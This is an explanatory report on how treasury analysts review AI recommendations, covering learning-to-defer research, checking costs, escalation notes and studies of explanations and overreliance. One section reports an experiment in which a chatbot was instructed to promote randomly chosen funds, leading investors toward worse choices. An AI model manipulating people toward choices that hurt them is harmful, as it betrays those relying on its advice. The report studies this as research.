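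A wide prediction interval alone doesn't justify a challenge either. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, separates ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, similar inputs have led to different outcomes before, so more data of the same sort won't help. If American customers always pay erratically in December, the interval should be wide, and a rerun will probably return the same width. A fact the model lacks, such as a payment date that a customer has promised by phone, might narrow it. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. If the largest customer has just been sold, even a narrow interval may be unreliable, and the analyst needs to consult someone who knows the new owners.

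### Is the check worth its cost?

A challenge costs time even when it finds nothing. It is worthwhile when:

probability that the recommendation is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of checking and delay

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the $9m figure is wrong, and a search through the invoices would find the error 60 per cent of the time. Finding it would avoid a loss of €180,000, roughly the cost of buying the missing dollars when a hedge turns out $2m too large and the euro has fallen to $1.00. The check is then worth 10% × 60% × €180,000 = €10,800. If it costs €5,000 (€1,000 in staff time and €4,000 that the firm charges itself for carrying the dollar risk another day), the analyst should challenge. If the chance of error were 4 per cent, the check would be worth only €4,320, so the analyst should not challenge.

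The break-even probability of error is €5,000 ÷ (60% × €180,000), or about 4.6 per cent. This is the most useful of the figures because the analyst only has to judge whether the probability of error is above or below it.

A reviewer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop checking. Out of 100 recommendations like this one, 10 are wrong, the check catches 6 of them, and 4 errors remain among the 94 that pass. A clean result lowers the chance of error from 10 to about 4.3 per cent. A second check of the same quality and price would then be worth about €4,600, which is less than it costs. Even this estimate is too high, because searching the same invoices in the same way will mostly miss the same errors. Cheap checks should come first, even if they catch few errors. A phone call that catches only one error in ten is still worth €1,800 in this case and takes five minutes.

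The formula leaves out false alarms. If the search leads the reviewer to reject 5 per cent of sound recommendations, and each mistake costs €20,000, the value of the search falls by another €900.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, apply the same comparison to a forecasting system that can pay an expert for an answer. Asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. They also show that an inaccurate adviser may be worth asking if the errors are predictable. A weather model that always forecasts too high becomes useful once someone corrects for the usual error, and so does a sales director who always overstates orders by a fifth. But they assume that asking doesn't affect the outcome, which is true when forecasting the weather. An analyst can't count on that, because the rate of $1.10 may be gone by the time the answer arrives.

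### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Formal work on when to pass a case on began with pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for a machine that can either answer a case or reject it, leaving it to someone else. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. If p is the probability that the machine's answer is right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers when p is above 0.8 and so makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

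In the hedging example, passing the case on costs €5,000 and an error costs €180,000, so c is 0.028. Under Chow's rule the analyst would have to be 97.2 per cent sure before acting alone, compared with 95.4 per cent under the checking formula. Chow's threshold is higher because his rule fixes the cost of rejection, as if whoever receives the case always gets it right.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. The system compares its own expected loss with that of the next decision-maker. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the next decision-maker's loss is always the same. If the accounts department misses 40 per cent of errors, passing the hedge on leaves 40 per cent of the expected loss in place. Adding the €5,000 and comparing the total with the expected loss from acting alone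 gives the 4.6 per cent threshold again, if accounts introduces no new errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

Seniority is therefore a poor guide to who should receive a doubtful case. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma, and a doctor who is even worse at it. Sending those patients to the doctor would lead to more missed melanomas. Similarly, a treasurer who looks at hedges between meetings may be worse than the analyst at noticing a duplicated invoice. The question about the limit should go to the treasurer, and the question about the invoice should go to accounts.

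*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows that handing over a whole case can be wrong even when the expert knows something the model doesn't. In its constructed example, the right answer is one of four and depends on two facts. The model sees one fact, the expert sees the other, and each alone is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can beat 50 per cent, but a model that asks the expert for the missing fact is always right. Real cases are rarely this simple, and a treasurer can usually see the forecast as well. Still, the example is a good argument for challenging before escalating when only a fact is missing. If a salesperson knows that an order has fallen through, the analyst should add that to the forecast rather than ask the salesperson to choose the hedge.

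The person who receives escalations also has limited time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert is better than all the others, a rule that ignores workload sends every case to that expert. Their method for assigning fraud alerts accounts for each reviewer's capacity and the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms, and it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. The nine fraud analysts were simulated, so the result doesn't show how people cope with a full queue. Pugnana and colleagues also show that, with a fixed number of questions, the best policy is to ask them where the expected improvement is greatest. A treasurer with time for three optional escalations a day should therefore get the three where their view is expected to help most, not the first three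 to arrive. Analysts must still escalate every breach of a limit, however small the expected improvement, because they lack the authority to decide those cases themselves.

In most of this research, the machine decides when to involve a person. Mozannar and Sontag note that the reverse setting is a person deciding whether to accept a machine's answer. The comparison of costs still applies there, but the analyst has to supply the probabilities.

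### Where the probabilities and costs come from

Those probabilities are hard to obtain. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each type of answer, because estimates may be too high for one type and too low for another. On remote-sensing images of farmland, this gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold at every rejection rate they plotted, up to 20 per cent. However, they tuned the thresholds on the test images used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds. A treasury might reasonably use different thresholds for hedges and cash buffers, but it would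 need enough past cases of each to set them.

A firm that hedges once a quarter has twenty cases after five years. If two of those hedges were wrong, that suggests an error rate of 10 per cent, which is high enough to make the €5,000 check worthwhile. But a system with a true error rate of 4 per cent, which is too low to justify the check, would produce two or more errors in twenty cases about one time in five. Pooling records with other firms would give more cases, but those firms' customers pay differently.

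The rate can also change while the firm is still measuring it. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, since a forecaster who is reliable under ordinary demand may become less so when demand shifts. Its system learns from an archive of every available expert's past forecasts and the outcomes, because once in use it receives only the forecasts it requests. It had the lowest average cost compared with eight other methods on three real datasets. A treasury could keep a similar archive with little effort by recording the analyst's and the treasurer's own forecasts each quarter, even when nobody uses them. The archive won't help much with a kind of disruption that it doesn't contain.

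Without good records, the analyst will fall back on an impression, which can be affected by how the explanation is written. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults the same personal-finance recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community. The style changed how participants judged the advice, and they preferred the planner's style even when it was unlabelled. They were not professional reviewers, who may be harder to sway. Even so, an analyst should raise or lower the 10 per cent because of something specific in the data, not because the explanation reads well.

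The loss is uncertain too. It is €180,000 if the euro falls to $1.00, but if the euro rises, the surplus hedge makes money. If the analyst gives that fall a 50% chance and counts every other outcome as no loss, the expected loss is €90,000 and the check is worth €5,400, barely more than its cost. With inputs this rough, the formula can separate obvious cases, but reviewers shouldn't give much weight to a result near break-even.

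### Setting aside keeps the current position

A machine with a reject option can decline to answer, but a treasury's dollars remain either exposed or hedged whatever the analyst decides. Madras and colleagues similarly point out that when a model passes on a case, someone eventually has to decide it.

Setting aside a wrong recommendation could cost more than following it. Suppose the duplicate is real and the firm should expect $8m, not $10m. Selling the recommended $9m would leave it over-hedged by $1m, which costs about €90,000 if the euro falls to $1.00. Selling nothing would leave all $8m unhedged, which costs about €610,000 if the euro rises to $1.20.

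The analyst should therefore compare a faulty recommendation with what will happen without it. A third option is often better than both. If the analyst has confirmed three invoices worth $6m, they can sell $6m forward on their own authority and deal with the rest tomorrow. The recommended €6m cash buffer needs the same comparison. Rejecting it means choosing €4m, and someone should be able to explain why €4m is enough.

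Challenges and escalations also leave the position open, so before sending the question, the analyst needs an agreed deadline and an agreed fallback in case nobody answers.

### What an escalation must carry

In terms of the checking formula, a treasurer who receives only the summary the analyst has already read has almost no chance of finding an error, but the delay costs just as much.

An example in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) shows why it is better to choose what to send and who receives it together. A bank can send a suspicious transaction to a model that specialises in transactions or one that specialises in account security. It can also buy the account's recent history, a report on the device used, or nothing. The bank chooses among the six combinations of model and evidence, because the history may help one model while the device report helps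 the other. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but the same reasoning applies to people. The treasurer needs the cost of staying within the limit, and a credit specialist needs the customer's payment history.

For the $9m hedge, a sufficient note might read:

"The system recommends selling $9m forward for 90 days. My limit is $8m, so I need your decision on the last $1m. I have checked the three largest invoices, worth $6m, against the ledger, but not the other 197. One customer's name appears twice, and accounts will confirm by 3pm whether that is a duplicate. If it is, the hedge falls to $7.2m and I won't need an exception. If the invoices are fine but I haven't heard from you by 3.45, I will sell $8m. I have attached the invoices, the forecast range and the system's full explanation."

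The note includes what the treasurer has to decide, what nobody has checked and what will happen if the treasurer doesn't reply. It leaves out whether the analyst thinks $9m is a good idea. The analyst's view may well be worth hearing, but if the treasurer reads it first, they may approve the analyst's judgement instead of forming their own.

### What to record

Every record should identify the reviewer, the time, the version of the recommendation, and the data and explanation the reviewer saw. The reviewer should write down the reasons before the outcome is known, so that hindsight cannot influence them. What else the record should include depends on whether the reviewer acts on the recommendation, escalates it, challenges it or sets it aside.

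| Outcome | What the record should add |
|---|---|
| Act | What the reviewer checked, what they left unchecked, and any doubt they decided was not worth pursuing |
| Challenge | The doubtful input or step, who was to check it and by when, what they found, and whether the recommendation changed |
| Escalate | The question, the evidence sent with it, who decided, and whether they added any checks of their own |
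| Set aside | The false premise and how the reviewer knew, the position left in place, who is responsible for it, and when to look again |

After a year or two, these records begin to replace the guesses in the checking formula. If the treasury has challenged thirty recommendations and found errors in three, the probability of error times the chance of finding it is around 10 per cent for recommendations that looked doubtful enough to challenge. This figure doesn't apply to the recommendations the analyst accepted, where errors may have gone unnoticed. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that can ask people or software for help, because nobody learns whether help would have mattered unless the agent asks. Its method therefore also asks for help in a small, random share of the cases that look safe. A treasury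 could likewise fully check a random one in ten of the recommendations its analysts were ready to accept.

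## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

An analyst given an understandable explanation may still approve a bad hedge, because nothing makes them work through the reasoning. To test how people use explanations, researchers typically give them a task, an AI's answer and sometimes the reasons for it, then count how often they accept wrong answers. The tasks have involved beer reviews, mazes, loans and index funds. None of the experiments below asked treasurers to review a hedge or a cash buffer, so applying the findings to those decisions requires extrapolation.

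### The experiments up to 2024

In early studies, people given an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people working alone, but they may have improved only by agreeing with the AI more often, without getting better at judging its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI would have done better still with no human involved. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting its every answer.

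Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone on every task, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

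In a pilot on beer reviews, one group of 50 people saw highlights supporting only the AI's answer, while another group of 50 also saw highlights supporting the opposite answer. The second group was less likely to accept wrong answers, presumably because the extra highlights drew attention to evidence against the AI, but it performed worse overall. Showing an analyst the arguments for and against a hedge might likewise make them more sceptical without making them more accurate.

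Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the tasks were part of the reason. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it, and that many earlier explanations didn't reduce that effort. For example, guessing the calories in each ingredient of a meal is about as hard as guessing the calories in the whole meal, so an AI that lists its guesses for the ingredients hasn't made its total easier to check.

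Five studies with 731 participants tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI, using mazes and a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, which matches earlier findings. On harder mazes they did, and the reduction was larger when the explanation took less effort to understand. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. Mazes are unusually well suited to showing a benefit from explanations, because finding a route can be slow while checking whether a proposed route runs into a wall is quick.

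Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation. An accurate account of how the model reasoned may therefore not help the reviewer decide. They also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the reviewer's strategy. Accepting a wrong recommendation can still be a sensible strategy if the system has a good record and the reviewer had no practical way to spot the error.

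*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone did better. A firm may still need a person to approve its hedges for reasons of authority, but it shouldn't assume that the approval improves them.

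### Trust, acceptance and catching errors

Studies of explanations measure at least three different things that are easily confused. Trust is what people think of the system or its advice, usually measured as a rating. Acceptance is how often they follow the advice. Correct acceptance or rejection is how often they follow sound advice and reject unsound advice. An analyst might rate a system highly and still reject a hedge it recommends, or distrust the system but approve the hedge to save time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people performed best under the conditions they trusted and liked least.

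Only correct acceptance or rejection bears on review, because a firm pays for a review to separate good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose a share q of the recommendations is right, and the reviewer accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The share the reviewer handles correctly is:

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

If a new style of explanation makes the reviewer agree more often, raising both a and b by d, the share changes by (2q − 1) × d. The share therefore rises whenever the system is right more than half the time, even though the reviewer has become no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

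A reported gain in accuracy can hide an increase in the number of wrong recommendations accepted. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. The analyst handles 77 correctly. If a persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, accuracy improves by 8 points, to 85 per cent, but the analyst accepts six wrong recommendations instead of five.

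If each error that gets through costs €180,000 and each sound recommendation rejected costs €20,000, as in the checking formula, the firm gains nothing from the change. The total cost is €1.26m both before and after. If each missed error costs more than €180,000, the firm loses money on the explanation even though it made reviewers more accurate.

A study must therefore include wrong recommendations and report what people did with them separately. Many don't.

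### What changes trust and acceptance

The vignette experiment by Kapadia and colleagues is the clearest example of a study of trust. It compared the same advice in the styles of an AI, a planner and an online community. The advice covered eight decisions, such as paying off a credit card. An AI wrote it first, and the researchers checked it before rewriting it by hand in the other two styles. Each participant rated four pieces of advice. Some saw the matching source label, some no label and some a false one.

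Participants rated the same advice as clearer and more fitting in the planner's style than in the AI's, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They were also less concerned that the advice was harmful or misleading, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though they did not rate the planner's style as any better at acknowledging risk.

The participants received $3 whatever they answered, and they reported only whether they would feel comfortable following the advice. The recommendations were all meant to be sound, so there were no errors to catch. The experiment shows that wording alone can reassure people, but not that a professional style makes them accept bad advice. If a vendor rewrote its explanations of a hedge to sound like an experienced treasurer, an analyst might worry less even though the hedge was the same.

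A field experiment at a large German savings bank went further and measured what people did with money. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 130 of the bank's clients whether to invest in each of ten real personal loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Clients had €100 to invest for each loan and decided once before receiving advice and again afterwards. At least one client in ten would be drawn by lottery to receive the proceeds of one of their decisions, chosen at random.

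One group of clients was told that its advice came from an AI, another that it came from a banker working with an AI, and the third that it came from a banker, although the third group's bankers had also used the AI. All three groups received a recommendation and a risk category for each loan. On the four loans where the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice, clients followed it 79.2 per cent of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3 per cent of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, a banker's involvement raised acceptance by 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for differences in the advice and the clients. The increase was 21.3 points for the riskier loans and 9.4 points for the safer ones, but the second figure was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

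Clients followed advice from "a banker" about as closely as advice from "a banker working with an AI", so the effect probably didn't come from a belief that two advisers are better than one. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues traced it mainly to emotional trust in the source. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that included both sound and unsound suggestions. People followed suggestions most closely when they came from a human using an AI tool, deviating from them 9 per cent less in their allocations than people advised by a human alone.

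The bank's clients benefited from their greater trust. Yang and colleagues estimate that the clients' final payoffs were about 45 per cent higher than under AI-only advice. This may be because seven of the ten recommendations were right. By the formula above, if the extra 15.5 points of acceptance were spread evenly over good and bad advice, correct decisions would rise by 0.4 × 15.5, or 6.2 points. If only three in ten recommendations had been right, the same increase in acceptance would have reduced correct decisions by 6.2 points. Yang and colleagues warn against applying the result where the AI is unreliable.

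The bankers' part of the experiment is closer to review. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk category, and earned €10 for a correct recommendation on each of two randomly chosen decisions. They had the final say, and although they moved towards the AI, they still ended with a different recommendation in 30 per cent of cases. Overall, these changes did not detectably improve on the AI's recommendations. The bankers' final accuracy was 3 percentage points below the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. They had only the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, so they had less chance to contribute something it lacked than an analyst who can phone the sales department.

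### Correct and biased advice on the same choice

The Bayreuth experiment does separate good advice from bad. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to set up a savings plan and then choose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. The final sample of 3,700 participants included those who played an adviser or a bank. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to put into the index in each of six periods, and saw the fees only afterwards. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent.

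Both funds grow at the same rate, so the better fund for a given payment is the one that leaves more after fees, whatever the index does. For a payment of 100 units, A leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 and B leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18, so B is better. For a payment of 45 units, A leaves 39.13 and B leaves 37.83, so A is better. B becomes the better fund when the payment exceeds about 67 units.

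One group of investors chose without advice. A second group exchanged messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. A third group used the same chatbot, presented as the bank's own, and knew that the bank might profit from their choice. Each investor in the fourth group talked to another participant, who had to promote one fund and earned a £2.50 commission if the investor picked it.

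The table shows how often investors chose the promoted fund. The first row has no promoted fund, so it shows the share of investors who, unaided, chose each of the better and worse funds.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when advised to | Chose the worse fund when advised to | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% | 36.3% | 27.4 |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% | 21.6 |
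| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% | 25.2 |
| Human lay adviser | 80.1% | 51.2% | 28.9 |

The chatbots greatly increased agreement with both good and bad advice. The gap in the last column measures how well investors told the two apart, and no source of advice clearly widened it. Most of these percentages are based on about 300 investors, so chance could explain the differences between the gaps. Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference either, so labelling a recommendation as coming from an interested party may not be much of a safeguard.

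The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) adds that people who invested larger amounts chose correctly more than 87 per cent of the time without advice, but less than 50 per cent of the time after misleading AI advice. The university concludes that the advice led financially capable people away from good decisions. However, the 87 per cent may not reflect financial ability, because only about 28 per cent of people who invested smaller amounts chose correctly without advice. If the two groups divide at the amount where the better fund changes, most people in both groups had picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. This rule of thumb gives the right answer for larger amounts, but people would give it up more easily than a conclusion they had worked out.

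The experiment also gave people little reason to check. Under its payment rule, if the index grew at its average rate, choosing the better fund was worth about 6 pence to someone investing 100 units a period, and at most about 9 pence to anyone. People could have done the arithmetic in a minute or two, but many would reasonably not bother for that sum. The results therefore show how far people follow an articulate adviser when checking is possible but earns them little. They don't isolate the effect of explanations, because no group received a recommendation without a conversation.

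### Explanations that people choose not to open

In most experiments the explanation appears on the screen automatically, but at work people often have to click a link to see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied whether people want to see explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI had predicted which borrowers were riskier. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see its predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

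Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The explanation could reveal that the AI was counting a borrower's race or sex against them. Participants who learned this were more likely to overrule the AI and share the money equally, which could cost them their bonus. The avoidance faded when Chan framed the explanations as purely financial or hid the demographic details.

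So people avoided information that would have made a profitable choice uncomfortable, rather than explanations in general. Hedging rarely involves a borrower's race or sex, but an analyst whose bonus depends on keeping hedging costs down may still prefer not to open the page showing that a cheap hedge leaves most of the exposure uncovered. Whether analysts erred toward hedging too little or too much would depend on what their bonuses rewarded.

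Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. The explanation would show whether the gap was the reason. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate.

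This made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants now knew that the AI had misread the gap and could correct for the error. If something else had caused the label, the certificate mattered much less. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent, as though the new fact had made it unnecessary. The amount rose by 23.7 per cent when the researcher guided them through the reasoning.

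An analyst can easily make the same mistake. When a salesperson mentions that the largest American order has fallen through, the analyst may feel they know enough and skip the explanation. But whether the news matters depends on how much of the $10m forecast came from that order, which the analyst would learn from the explanation. Private knowledge and explanations work best together, so it is worth opening the explanation after hearing news as well as before.

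### Do explanations persuade or inform?

Sceptics argue that explanations mostly persuade, since people take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence and agree more, whether or not the reasons are good. An experiment reported in September 2026 gives this view its best recent support, because its participants already did this kind of work. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators review innovation proposals (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that a plain recommendation to pass or reject a proposal brought the evaluators' judgements closer to those of four experts. Adding an explanation written by a language model removed the improvement.

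The explanations had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but they also turned down substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Persuasive explanations can therefore lead reviewers to refuse good proposals as well as approve bad ones. In a treasury, a well-written case for not hedging could be as dangerous as one for hedging too much.

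Those who think explanations can inform reviewers reply that these experiments tested explanations nobody could check. A paragraph on why a proposal lacks novelty contains opinions, and an evaluator can test them only by judging the proposal again from scratch. Highlighted words in a beer review have the same weakness, because even if the highlights are accurate, the reader needs the rest of the review to know whether the AI missed the point. On this view, the results of Bansal and colleagues and the 2026 experiment are unsurprising, and they provide little evidence about an explanation that links a hedge to its invoices.

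Many of the results are consistent with both views. The maze experiments support the reply to the sceptics, because the sceptical view alone doesn't explain why easier explanations and larger rewards should reduce overreliance. Chan's second experiment also supports the reply, because an explanation there could improve a decision by telling people how to use something they knew and the AI didn't. The vignette study fits the sceptical view better, since the three styles didn't differ in anything people could check. Greubel and colleagues' results are harder to assign to either side. The investors could see the fees and the arithmetic was easy, so they could have checked for errors, but most of those who received bad AI advice still followed it. Sceptics can fairly say that people won't necessarily check advice just because they can. Their opponents can point to the 6 pence, and note that nobody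 had told the chatbot to set out the calculation.

The reply explains more of the evidence, but even if it is right, explanations usually persuade reviewers unless they are designed to make checking easy and the reviewer has a reason to check. A firm that adds a paragraph of reasons to its approval screen should therefore expect its analysts to agree with the recommendations more often, and should not assume that they will catch more errors.

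How much a good explanation helps also depends on where the error is. In the $9m hedge, a list of the largest invoices makes a duplicate easy to spot, and a line stating the analyst's limit makes a breach obvious. Like the solution to a maze, these errors are slow to find but quick to check. A forecast that is $1m too high because American demand is about to weaken is more like an innovation proposal. The analyst can read the reasons but can verify them only by forming their own view of American demand, and a persuasive paragraph may then do more harm than good. It would make sense to give reviewers detailed evidence on data, limits and trade terms, and to present the forecast with its range, its past accuracy and very little argument.

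### From loans and lay people to treasuries

Most participants in these studies were members of the public, and professionals might behave differently. A treasurer knows the firm's customers, may recognise an implausible figure at once, and faces the consequences of the decision. Professionals also see the same system repeatedly and can learn where it fails. But they work under deadlines and may have approved dozens of sound recommendations before a bad one arrives.

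The evidence on professionals is thin, but it doesn't suggest that expertise protects people from accepting wrong recommendations. The 228 evaluators were experienced, and the explanations still cancelled the benefit of the recommendations. The bankers in the German experiment did no better than the AI they were reviewing. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes a study with the sample closest to a treasury: 115 financial executives, 62 per cent of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. The executives valued a patent for a fictitious company after seeing an auditor's estimate. When the company already used AI, they moved nearly 20 per cent closer to the auditor's figure if it came from an AI rather than a human, a difference of about $1m in the patent's value. This shows that senior finance staff will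 act on an AI's estimate, but the study did not test whether they could recognise a bad one.

Loan decisions are also simpler than hedging decisions. Researchers can score every answer about a loan by whether it was repaid, but a hedge involves choosing a size, a date and an instrument, and a sound hedge can still lose money. Participants in experiments can usually only accept or reject a recommendation, whereas an analyst can also ask accounts to check an invoice or send the question to the treasurer. An explanation that prompted a good question would be valuable even if it didn't change the analyst's first opinion, but experiments that count only final choices would miss this benefit.

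Wrong answers are also much more common in experiments than a firm would tolerate. Three of the ten loan recommendations were wrong, and the chatbot in the Bayreuth experiment promoted a fund at random, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If only one hedge recommendation in twenty is wrong, an analyst may go years without seeing a bad one, and checking will feel like wasted effort even while it is still useful.

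The sizes of these effects therefore don't carry over to a treasury. A 15.5-point rise in acceptance among bank clients doesn't mean that a treasurer's approval would move an analyst by the same amount. The direction is a safer guide, because in several different tasks people, including some experienced ones, agreed with recommendations more often without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The strength of the effect on a particular analyst probably also depends on how sure they are of their own analysis before they read the explanation.

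## How does reviewers' confidence in their own analysis change the review?

Suppose the analyst estimates dollar receipts of $8m before opening the system's forecast, which has a median of $10m. The $2m gap comes from the duplicated invoice. An analyst who trusts their estimate will look through the invoices, while one who assumes they have missed a customer will discard the estimate and approve the hedge.

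Having an analysis, being confident in it, being right and being calibrated are different things, though people often treat them as the same. A reviewer has an analysis if they have worked out an answer from something other than the recommendation. They are confident if they think that answer is likely to be right, whether or not it is. They are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

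Confidence, sound analysis, correct answers and calibration can each occur without the others. Someone with a hunch that the dollar will rise can be confident without having analysed anything. An analyst who counts a duplicate $2m invoice but forgets a genuine one for the same amount still gets the correct total of $8m, because the two errors happen to cancel. Someone who is right only half the time is well calibrated if they put their confidence at 50%.

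A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a person's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose an analyst gives ten answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets six right, then ten at 90 per cent and gets seven right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 20 points, so the error is 10 points. With so few answers in each group, even a perfectly calibrated analyst would usually have an error above zero.

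### Trust in the system and confidence in oneself

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. By this account, an analyst who gives the system's estimate a 75 per cent chance of being right will go with it if they give their own estimate a 60 per cent chance, but not if they give their own an 80 per cent chance.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that researchers have concentrated on trust in AI and neglected self-confidence. On this account, reviewers can over-rely on a system because they trust it too much or because they trust themselves too little. The remedies differ, because a warning about the system's error rate won't do much for an analyst who over-relies on it because they doubt their own arithmetic.

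Reviewers can miss errors if they go with whoever is more likely to be right, even though this is a sensible way to choose between two answers. Suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time, and the analyst knows both figures but can't tell which cases are harder. An analyst who applies this rule will follow the system every time and catch none of its errors. The analyst's review is useful only if they look further when they disagree with the system.

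### The chain that catches an error

A reviewer who catches a wrong recommendation has formed a view of their own, found that it exposes the error, and done something about the disagreement. The chance of catching the error is therefore:

chance of forming an independent view × chance that the view reveals the error × chance of acting on the disagreement

Each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer has a 0.5 chance of forming a view, a 0.6 chance of that view being right, and a 0.5 chance of acting on a disagreement. The reviewer would then catch 15 of every 100 wrong recommendations. Perfect analysis would raise that only to 25, while either forming a view every time or acting on every disagreement would raise it to 30.

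A reviewer's analysis has to use independent data as well as come from an independent person. An analyst who rebuilds the forecast from the same ledger, however carefully, will count the same invoice twice, get the same $10m, and feel more confident in it than before.

A firm can't multiply averages across its staff either. Suppose one analyst's chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and another's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are again 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 15 per cent. But the first analyst catches about 58 per cent of errors and the second less than 1 per cent, so together they catch 29 per cent if they share the work equally, and whether an error is caught depends largely on which of them reviews it.

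Low confidence can keep reviewers from doing their own analysis or from trusting the result. An analyst who expects to do worse than the system has little reason to spend an hour on their own estimate. An analyst who does spend the hour may still assume that the $8m is their own mistake, in which case the firm gets nothing from the analysis it paid for.

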